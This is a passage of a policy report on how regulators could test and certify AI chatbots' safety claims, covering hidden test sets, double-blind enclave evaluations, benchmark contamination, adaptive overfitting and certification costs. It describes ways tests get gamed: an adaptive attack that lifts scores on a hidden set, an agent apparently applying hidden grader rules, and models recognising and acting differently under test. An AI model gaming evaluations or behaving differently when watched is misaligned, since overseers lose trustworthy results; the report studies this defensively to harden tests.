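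n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which finds a gap one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the test detects a real gap of the stated size four times in five. For pass rates of 98% and 95%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671, and the squared gap is 0.0009. The formula gives about 585 items in each part.

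With 300 open and 300 hidden items, the test would miss a gap between 98% and 95% about half the time. To tell 98% from 97%, it would need about 3,800 of each. Since public items are easier to reuse, a test builder might prefer to make the open part larger. With four open items for every hidden one, as at MIDRC, 1,828 open items and 457 hidden ones would be enough to tell 98% from 95%. Even with unlimited open items, the test would still need about 414 hidden ones.

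A test needs more questions when pass rates are closer to 50%, because chance affects those rates more. DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with NIST's AI centre, has 600 questions, according to FedScoop, and the best models get about 67% right. If Scale had an equally large public set, it could reliably detect a gap between scores on the two sets only if the gap were about eight percentage points or more.

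As with a run of clean results, the formula assumes independent items, so a test like VERA-MH would need 585 different simulated users in each part instead of its current ten.

Even a large, reliable gap does not prove that the developer tuned its system, since random division can leave one part slightly harder. The tester can check for this with a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the items. If that model does equally well on both parts, a difference in difficulty is a much less likely explanation for the gap in the developer's chatbot's scores.

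### Scoring, reporting and replacing items

The tester has to fix the scoring before it runs the hidden items. It also has to tell the developer what counts as a failure, even if it follows Truong and colleagues in keeping the content private. It should record any item it later removes as faulty, because it could otherwise change the score by quietly dropping items.

The organization holding the test then has to decide how much of the result to release. A list of the failed items would give away the test. A single total would reveal very little about the test, but the developer wouldn't know what to fix. MLCommons, an industry and academic group that runs AI benchmarks, publishes an overall grade for its AILuminate safety test and a grade for each of the 12 kinds of hazard the test covers, including suicide and self-harm. A developer can learn that its chatbot handles self-harm badly without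 learning which prompts it failed.

AILuminate has more than 24,000 test prompts in English, and MLCommons published reports on 13 systems under version 1.0. Anyone can download 1,200 demonstration prompts from a larger practice set. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts hidden and runs those tests privately. It has added a French version and worked on versions in Chinese and Hindi.

Hidden prompts do not stay secret forever, so MLCommons keeps a reserve of replacements that no model has processed. When a prompt leaves the official test, the tester can publish it so that outsiders can look for mistakes and developers have more material for practice. The replacement has to be as hard as the original, or a change in a chatbot's score from one year to the next may reflect the new prompts rather than a change in the chatbot.

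Keeping a test secret does not improve its content. MLCommons warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. The organization's experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, but messages from a real user in distress may be unclear and hard to assess.

### Running the test where the developer cannot see it

The most established hidden tests for AI are probably NIST's evaluations of face recognition. A developer sends NIST a compiled program without its source code. NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs from government sources, such as visa applications and police records, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Participation is free and voluntary. Developers get a small set of sample images to check that the program works on NIST's system, but they never receive the test photographs.

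For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched people from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. A developer could not easily have hidden such a finding, because NIST held the photographs, ran the algorithms and published the results. In 2023, NIST split its face testing into two programs, one for recognising faces and one for analysing them, for instance to estimate age.

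NIST is now trying something similar for a wider range of AI. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) announced in July, began with three image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers can submit models, and other organisations can submit data that nobody else has and a task to perform on it. A hospital could in principle supply a hidden test without running the models itself.

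NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) started with results from one model and for now will accept only a few more models and tests, according to a NIST road map (2026). NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and publish each model's name, its score and the uncertainty in that score. It aims eventually to have hundreds of tests. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret, and lists no fee among the conditions for taking part.

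AITE's first three tasks do not test safety claims about chatbots. NIST warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new data, and does not endorse the products it tests. A regulator could copy how AITE holds the data and runs the models, but it would have to find its own test items and set its own pass mark.

Some test data cannot leave the institution that holds them. MLCommons' MedPerf platform handles this by sending medical AI systems to hospitals, which test them on their own patients' records. This only works if the developer is willing to give the hospitals a copy of its system.

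### Why a closed model's interface exposes the test

Developers of the largest language models are rarely willing to give outside testers their model weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous in the wrong hands. Testers therefore usually work through an application programming interface (API), which passes their prompts to the model on the developer's computers and returns its answers.

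Encryption protects test prompts in transit, but the developer's computers must decrypt them before the model can process them. The developer can then store the readable text, either deliberately or because a routine system keeps copies for fixing faults or detecting abuse. If that text later ends up in training data, the test items are no longer hidden, and the tester may never find out. The developer may also recognise the tester's account and so know which users are running a safety test.

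This problem does not arise with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the tester can run them on its own machines. For closed models, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the difficulty a mutual privacy problem. Each side wants to keep information private that the other seems to need for its role in the test. The developer wants to protect its weights, its design and the details of its safeguards. The tester wants to protect its items and sometimes its methods, and in fields such as cybersecurity the items may be dangerous.

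Bucknall and colleagues point to a test of OpenAI's o3 model as an example of what testers do in this position. The organisers of ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle test described above, ran o3 only on their "semi-private" items and kept their fully hidden ones away from it. This protected their best items but meant that nobody could use them to test o3.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, five organisations reported a way around this choice. Google DeepMind supplied a closed model, MLCommons supplied prompts, and OpenMined supplied PySyft, its open-source software for letting organisations use each other's data without seeing them. Two evaluators, AVERI and the government-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute, ran the tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

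It relies on secure enclaves, which are sealed environments on a computer whose chip encrypts everything they hold in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

An outsider also needs to know what software is running inside. The chip leaves the factory with secret numbers that let it sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that anyone can use to check the signatures. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs the hashes and sends them out, a process called attestation. If the software is open source and always builds into exactly the same file, an outsider can build it, compute the hashes and compare them with the signed ones.

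This protects one customer from the company that owns the computer, but a double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can inspect a simple program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. They send in their numbers only after checking that the enclave is running that program.

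AI evaluation is harder because the program itself may contain trade secrets. The developer does not want to show all the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do basic operations, such as adding tables of numbers, and cannot send data out of the enclave. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, so each side can approve code it has not fully read.

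The full procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and the two agree to work together.

2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.

3. Each side asks the enclave for signed hashes of its software and checks them.

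4. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can check that its code will work with it.

5. Each side uploads its real material, with parts of its code blacked out if it wishes.

6. Each side receives the other's code, with proof that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, and decides whether to accept it.

7. When both have accepted, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever parties they chose beforehand.

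AVERI used this system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate's reserve, covering hazards including self-harm, cyberattacks, hate speech, violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, using an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 AI chip. The Singapore institute separately tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The table shows what AVERI and Google could see in AVERI's test.

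| Item | AVERI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Yes | No |
| Gemini's answers | Yes | No |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Code that ran the model | Only part of it | Yes |
| AVERI's findings | Yes | Yes, in a confidential report |

Trask and colleagues' general design would let the enclave release only total scores. In the pilot, however, AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers and its staff graded them. AVERI's report to Google contained qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Neither Google nor AVERI published a safety score, and the technical report does not give the number of prompts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Gemini did well, or whether the test was large enough to detect a gap of a few points.

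The pilot does establish that two organisations were willing to trust the method with real secrets. OpenMined's earlier trial, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used only the public 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

"Frontier-class" in OpenMined's title is a generous description of Flash-Lite. It was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, it fitted on one chip, and by August 2026 it had been generally available for a year. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models will need many machines connected by encrypted links, a setup they have not yet tried.

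They estimate the extra computing at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, not from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing. They hope these checks will one day be as automatic as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. Until then, a start-up without lawyers and security engineers would find a double-blind test much harder to arrange than an ordinary one.

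### What the evaluators still had to trust

An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together to break it. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so AVERI relied on chips from Intel and NVIDIA to keep its prompts secret from Google.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The design's main advantage is that an evaluator can check the enclave for itself, but here part of that check relied on the company under test. Trask and colleagues concede that this requires more trust in Google. A regulator could ask for an enclave on another company's cloud and a verification service that the developer does not run, but the developer would then have to trust that company with its weights.

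Not all the software was open to inspection either. The approved-list method works if the model runs entirely on open-source components, but rewriting Google's own components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some code would remain unchecked. The enclave's operating system has public source code and published hashes, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys, so they have to rely on the external validation of Google's build process. The software at the lowest level of the processor is also secret, and everyone who uses the chip has to trust Intel for it.

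A more basic question for a regulator is whether the model in the enclave is the one on sale. Attestation identifies the software, but the published procedure has no step to confirm that the weights are those of the product customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between a test and a release, and suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about its design. An evaluator could also run the open items both inside the enclave and through the ordinary interface, and investigate if the answers differed by more than chance would explain. This would not require exposing any hidden prompts.

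Google could not see the prompts or the answers, so it could not easily challenge a mistake in AVERI's grading. The public had even less information. Hiding a test from the developer keeps the test secure but leaves the developer without protection if the test is flawed, which is one reason to have a panel review any result that would keep a product off the market.

An enclave also does not prevent selective reporting, because the two sides decide who receives the result and the procedure does not require them to publish it. The regulator should therefore require the evaluator to register each test before it starts and send the regulator the result directly.

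### A promise not to log

The usual alternative is a zero-logging agreement, under which the developer lets the evaluator use its API and promises not to store the prompts or answers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) credit such protocols and strict contracts with having long kept outside testers' prompts confidential, though they still consider technical protection a major step forward. The claim about confidentiality may well be true, but an evaluator has little way of checking it, because a breach would happen on computers it cannot inspect.

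The advantage of an enclave over a promise is clearest for accidents. With a promise, one badly configured system can copy the prompts into a log, and somebody who has never heard of the agreement can later add the log to a training set. With an enclave, the prompts are never readable on the developer's ordinary systems, so this mistake is much harder to make. The pilot gave weaker protection against deliberate cheating. Google ran the cloud, helped to verify the enclave and supplied code that nobody else could fully inspect, so AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat. That trust seems reasonable, given how much a company like Google would lose if it were exposed, but it would be less reasonable for a small developer whose survival depended on passing.

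A regulator could also accept that the API exposes its prompts and use each set only once. The work this takes depends on how hard the items are to write. If a clinician needs one hour to write and check each simulated user, a set of 585 would take about 15 working weeks, and fresh sets for ten developers would take nearly three years of one person's time. For short prompts that a researcher can write in two minutes, single-use sets are cheaper, and the regulator can do without enclaves. For clinical cases, an enclave would let the same 585 simulated users serve all ten developers, although even a well-guarded set becomes less reliable if developers can retake the test.

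## Whether publishing a test spoils it

Guarding a hidden test set takes lawyers, engineers and a lot of clinicians' time, which a regulator has reason to pay for only if a published test stops being informative. A test can lose its value in three ways, and hiding the items helps with only some of them, though people on each side often talk as if publication either ruins a test at once or does no harm.

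Contamination happens when the test items, or close copies, are in the text a model was trained on, so it can recite answers it could not have worked out. Tuning happens when a developer trains on similar cases, or adjusts its system until the score rises, without using the items themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and tuning "benchmaxxing". The cases can also stop resembling real use, even if every developer does nothing wrong. If teenagers find new ways of hinting at suicide, a test that clinicians wrote two years earlier will not include them.

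| How the test loses value | Best evidence that it has happened | Does hiding the items help? |
|---|---|---|
| Items enter training data | The model reproduces items nobody showed it | Yes, as long as they stay hidden |
| Developers tune to the test | Scores fall on new items of equal difficulty from other writers | Partly |
| Cases stop resembling use | Results in real use are worse than in the test | No |

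A lower score on new items fits all three explanations, and it also fits a fourth, that the new items are simply harder.

### Old and new prompts in safety tests

Most of the evidence about safety tests concerns guardrails, which are programs that read the messages going to or from a chatbot and block dangerous ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the highest score of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, which could be chance, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points.

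Young suggests that developers may have trained their guardrails on the public prompts, but accepts that the study cannot prove it. But the new prompts were also subtler. One public prompt asks for a script that hijacks people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, while one new prompt comes from somebody who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into a database. A guardrail trained on neither would probably be less likely to catch the second. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that the study's author expected to work.

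The mix of prompts also differed, with about 500 harmless prompts in the public set and 10 in the new one. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B allowed nearly everything, so it did well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones. Its score fell by 26 points, from 51.1% to 24.8%. If it allowed all ten harmless new prompts, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so the mix explains most of its drop. The mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop, which was at least 53 points on harmful prompts alone, however it handled the ten harmless new ones.

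Some of the public prompts were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) that people had used in 2022 and 2023. On average across the ten guardrails, about 46% of these still got through. If publishing a prompt were enough for guardrails to learn to catch it, they should have done much better on these. The study gives a regulator good reason not to rely on Qwen3Guard's public score, but it is weak evidence that publication caused the gap.

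*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger fall and presents it as evidence of memorisation, though its argument is weaker. Neves and colleagues tested detectors of jailbreaks and of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will read. A detector from the security company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on their 50 in-house items and 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

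It looks more like a mismatch between the detector and the test. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the detector does not catch jailbreak attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that it caught none of the harmful requests in a much larger collection either. Young counts JailbreakBench among the public benchmarks, so it was not really unseen.

Neves and colleagues tuned their own detector, which raises an alarm when its estimate of how likely a prompt is to be an attack passes a threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it scored 0.77 on the 50 in-house items. The team tried other thresholds on the same items, chose 0.65 and got 0.92. Its best score on JailbreakBench, at yet another threshold, was 0.71. A detector that raised an alarm for all 200 JailbreakBench prompts would have scored 0.67, because half of them are harmful. Neves and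 colleagues themselves warn against adjusting the threshold on the final test set.

### Learning a test's style

Fomin's main experiment separates tuning from memorisation better than either of these studies. Fomin trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal signals, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the standard check, which uses unseen prompts from the datasets used in training, the classifiers had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

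The classifiers probably weren't reciting memorised answers, since the researcher kept the test prompts out of training in both checks. They had apparently learned to recognise each dataset. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of those datasets was enough to label the prompt. Seven standard techniques for reducing this dependence on the source failed to close the gap. Part of the gap may still reflect harder or different tasks, because some datasets contain kinds of attack that the others lack.

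The result shows a weakness in matched public and hidden test sets like MIDRC's. They can reveal that a developer trained on the public items, but not that a system learned the collection's style, because the hidden items have the same style. On one of Fomin's datasets, classifiers labeled 94.5% of unseen prompts correctly when they were trained on other prompts from that dataset, and 69.1% when they were not.

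A regulator therefore needs two comparisons for a suicide-risk claim. Testing the chatbot on hidden cases by the same clinicians can reveal whether the developer trained on the public ones. Testing it on cases by other clinicians, who have read the definition of the claim but not the existing cases, can show whether it handles suicidal users who are written differently from the first group's. The second comparison is harder to interpret because the new cases may be more difficult, so clinicians should first rate the difficulty of both sets without knowing which is which.

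### When a model recites the test

The clearest proof of contamination is a model writing out test items that weren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four public base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to hold conversations. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original misspelling "examble".

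The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval, a programming test, that it recited | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
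| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last after the adjustment, which is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. The adjustment may also miss some contamination, because a model can learn from an item without reproducing it word for word.

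All four developers could have downloaded the same benchmarks, yet ERNIE recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's models recited none of it. Publishing a test makes contamination possible, but the amount seems to depend on how carefully a developer filters its data. That counts against the claim in *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, that public prompt-injection datasets almost certainly appear in the training data of any modern detector built on a language model. *Gate AI* offers no measurement to support this, and a dataset could appear in the training data without raising a score much.

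Developers can also cheat deliberately by training a model on a public test. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored well on the HELM Lite leaderboard after training on material from that benchmark, even though it lacked comparable general ability. A regulator therefore can't assume that a weak system will score poorly on a public test.

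*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines AI agents, with more ambiguous results. Two agents scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on 89 programming tasks after researchers changed the requirements or starting code. The drops suggest tuning, though some of the altered tasks may have been harder. On 9 of 63 tasks, one of the agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also mentioned grading rules that were not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on 1. When asked to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checked. Those ranges are in music textbooks, so this is weaker evidence than a copied misspelling. The paper also cites an earlier report that the agent kept applying a hidden rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as a lucky guess.

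None of these benchmarks tests safety. A regulator could run the same recitation check on VERA-MH's simulated users. But if the chatbot is closed, only its developer could run the check properly, because the method works best on a base model and companies rarely give outsiders access to one.

### Studies that find little gap

Models score almost the same on the public and private problems of some tests. One is a reasoning test from Meta, described in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), with 615 public problems and 205 private ones. However, Meta kept all 820 problems private until it had tested the models, so the similar scores show that it divided the problems well but don't yet show the effect of publishing them. Comparing the scores again a year after publication will be more informative.

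*GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Greek, reports correlations above 0.98 between models' scores on its public and private parts. The models therefore rank in nearly the same order on both, but their public scores could still be inflated, because the correlation would be unchanged if every model gained ten points on the public part. Such inflation would matter little to a buyer choosing between chatbots, who mostly needs the ranking, but it would matter to a regulator with a pass mark, who needs accurate scores.

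Two results from 2019 suggest that reusing tests may do less damage than people fear. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one part of a test while organisers keep another part for the final ranking. They found little sign that entrants had overfitted to the part with visible scores. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years, by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and the team thought slightly harder images were a likelier cause than reuse. However, image classifiers of that period were not trained on most of the public web, so contamination was less of a threat to them than it is to chatbots.

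### How often developers can retake a hidden test

The Kaggle result is reassuring partly because the worst case in theory is so bad. Suppose a developer has finished k systems before it sees any results, and submits all of them to a test with n independent items. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one system's score is wrong by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that any of the k scores is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

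ε = √(ln(40k) ÷ 2n)

The worst error therefore grows very slowly with the number of systems tested, roughly as √(log k / n) for k systems and n hidden items. With 585 hidden items, the margin is about 5.6 points for one system, 7.2 for ten and 9.5 for a thousand.

The problem is much worse when each result guides the next change. For example, a developer could submit 100 programs to a hidden test of 585 messages, about half of them dangerous, and learn only each program's total score. Each program labels messages as dangerous or harmless essentially at random, but always gives the same message the same label. By luck, some programs score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer then reverses the labels of those below 50% and lets all 100 programs vote on each message.

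Each program now agrees with the answer key on slightly more than half of these messages, and a vote combines their small advantages. The combined program scores about 63% on the hidden test, even though the developer never saw the test items, and 50% on everything else. The best of the 100 programs would score about 55% alone, and a vote among 585 programs would score about 79%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015.

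The √(k / n) pattern comes from the number of paths the developer could take. A test of 585 items can produce 586 different totals, so k rounds can produce up to 586ᵏ sequences of results, and each could lead the developer to a different system. This replaces log k in the formula with roughly k × log 586, so the error can grow like √(k / n), apart from a slowly growing factor. To keep the error constant, the tester has to double the number of items when it doubles the number of results it gives out.

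The tester can slow this down by revealing less, for example by reporting only "pass" or "fail" and stopping once a system passes. Until then a developer sees only failures, so it could have written its whole list of submissions in advance. The slower √(log k / n) growth then applies, provided the developer learns nothing about the items elsewhere. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that adding carefully chosen random noise to scores also helps. The error then grows roughly as k^(1/4)/√n, so the same test set can be used for far more retakes.

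Grades for each kind of hazard, like those MLCommons publishes for AILuminate, help an honest company learn more about what to fix, but they also make the test unreliable sooner. The regulator should therefore set the level of detail and the number of attempts together. With a set of 585 cases, it could justify allowing ten attempts if it reported only pass or fail. If it released full scores, a determined cheat could gain about four points in ten attempts and about 13 in a hundred.

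Retakes also make a lucky pass more likely, even with new items each time. The 300-conversation hidden test described earlier, which rejects a chatbot after two failures, passes a chatbot with a 1% failure rate about one time in five. Given three attempts on fresh sets, that chatbot has an almost even chance of passing at least once. An agency that allows retakes should therefore count earlier failures when it decides.

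Eventually the tester has to replace the items. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a benchmark that does this automatically by turning new academic papers into questions every six months. This suits subjects where other people are already producing new material. Safety cases are more like GIM's problems, which took experts an average of 11 hours each to write and check. At that rate, a new set of 585 cases would take one person working full time more than three years.

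### Cars that passed in the laboratory

For decades, independent bodies certified European cars against a public test. Until 2017, a new car model in the European Union had to go through a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds that any engineer could look up. An approved technical service ran or witnessed the test, and a national authority approved the car.

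The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, compared cars' official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. Cars on the road emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001, and about 40% more by the mid-2010s. Some of the growth in this gap came from tuning for the test, since manufacturers could raise tyre pressures, tape over gaps in the bodywork and test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range. The test also used gentle acceleration and kept the air conditioning off, so it represented real driving poorly.

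Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Software in its diesel cars recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had found high emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. In September 2015 US regulators accused the company of cheating, and it admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

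The approval bodies could have followed every rule and still approved these cars. An independent laboratory that correctly runs a published test on a product tuned for that test will get the same flattering result as the manufacturer. Independent testing protects the regulator from invented or sloppy results, but it can't correct a test that no longer reflects real use. Likewise, if a developer had trained a chatbot on VERA-MH's ten simulated users, an accredited laboratory that ran VERA-MH on it would confirm the score, and the laboratory's certificate would make the score look more trustworthy.

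The European Union responded with a new laboratory test and, for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, tests on public roads. The rules of the road tests are public, but traffic, weather and the route vary, so a manufacturer can't prepare its car for one exact drive. This is close to the idea of publishing the methods but keeping the cases unpredictable. Official carbon dioxide figures still come from the laboratory test. The new test narrowed the gap between those figures and emissions on the road, but the European Commission later found from fuel meters inside cars registered in 2021 that petrol and diesel models still emitted about a fifth more than their official figures.

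A further check for chatbots could work like the fuel meters. A certifier could regularly compare a chatbot's test results with clinicians' grades for a sample of its real conversations, used with the users' consent or with identifying details removed. If the chatbot did much worse in real conversations, the test would need replacing, whether or not anybody had cheated.

### Mistakes in tests that nobody can see

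When a test is kept secret, fewer people can look for mistakes in it. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI launched in November 2024 and has kept mostly unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update the next month addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Companies had quoted FrontierMath scores for a year and a half while outsiders could not check the faulty answer key.

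Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. The errors therefore mattered little to people who used FrontierMath to compare models. Similar errors would matter more to a safety regulator, because a faulty answer key can change which models pass. If the key were wrong on one item in ten, a chatbot that responded correctly to every item would score 90% and miss the 95% pass mark that Common Sense Media chose for its tests of ChatGPT.

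Publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will check it, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI made this public set of 500 programming tasks in 2024 by paying software developers to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. The remaining mistakes came to light only in February 2026, a year and a half later, when OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and OpenAI concluded that the contaminated benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

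A company whose product fails a regulator's test has a strong reason to search the test for mistakes, but it can do so only if the items are public. Publishing retired items reveals mistakes only after the regulator has made its decisions, so an independent panel should also read the hidden items before anyone uses them.

The people who hold the test items may also have their own interests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini, 2025) examines private data curators, companies such as Scale AI that both run hidden tests and sell training data. A curator could favour its customers on purpose, but it could also do so unintentionally. If its experts write training data for one developer and later grade answers from every developer, they will tend to prefer answers in the style they taught, which gives that customer's model an advantage even if it has seen none of the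 test items.

FrontierMath shows how hard it can be to keep these relationships apart. OpenAI supported the project, and in early 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. Epoch also accepted that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders who can't see the test or the contract have to take both organisations at their word. To avoid that position, a regulator should require anyone who holds a hidden set to disclose their customers and funders, and bar them from selling training data on the same subject to the companies they test.

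### When the model notices the test

Hiding the items does not stop a model from behaving differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's software relied on features that laboratories have in common, so it needed no advance information about a particular one. A language model could learn similar cues in training without anyone intending it. For example, simulated users may write too neatly, reveal their crisis at a convenient moment or never change the subject, and new cases written by the same clinicians will probably share these patterns.

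The tester can estimate how recognisable its cases are by mixing transcripts of simulated users with real ones, removing anything that gives away their origin, and asking clinicians and a separate language model to sort them. If the sorters do no better than chance, the chatbot probably can't tell either, though a more capable model might notice something they missed. If they sort most of the transcripts correctly, the tester should make the cases more realistic before spending money on keeping them secret.

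## What certification costs in money and time

The assessor's fee is only part of what a certificate costs a developer. Staff have to assemble the documents, often with help from consultants, and engineers have to fix any problems the assessor finds. The product's release may have to wait until this work is done, and some of the costs recur when the certificate expires or the product changes. Published estimates rarely separate these items, and most estimates for AI are forecasts because few developers have yet put an AI product through certification.

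### Forecasts for AI

The best-known estimate is that complying with what became the EU's AI Act would cost 17% of the investment in an AI system. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. Some readers took it to mean 17% of all AI investment in Europe. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, explained that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, about 10% of the total, and in full only to companies that would otherwise do none of the required work. On those assumptions, compliance would cost at most 1.7% of all AI investment.

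The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, estimated that the law would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It argued that the Act would label more than a third of the non-financial economy, by value, as high risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high risk. The two shares measure different things, since a sector can be listed as high risk even if most of the AI it uses is not.

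They also disagreed about quality management systems, a company's documented procedures for controlling how it builds its products. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, included the cost of setting one up, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called this misleading because, in their view, most companies making AI systems already have one. Each side may be right about some companies, since a maker of heart monitors will have such a system but a start-up with its first chatbot probably won't.

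The cost could be severe for a company starting from nothing. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that profits would fall by 40% at an average small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, which implies a bill of €400,000. The consultancy Intellera (2022) objected that the Commission's study did not distinguish between companies that provide AI and those that use it, and that it treated costs as linear. A linear estimate understates the burden on small firms if writing the procedures costs a company of ten people nearly as much as it costs a company of a thousand.

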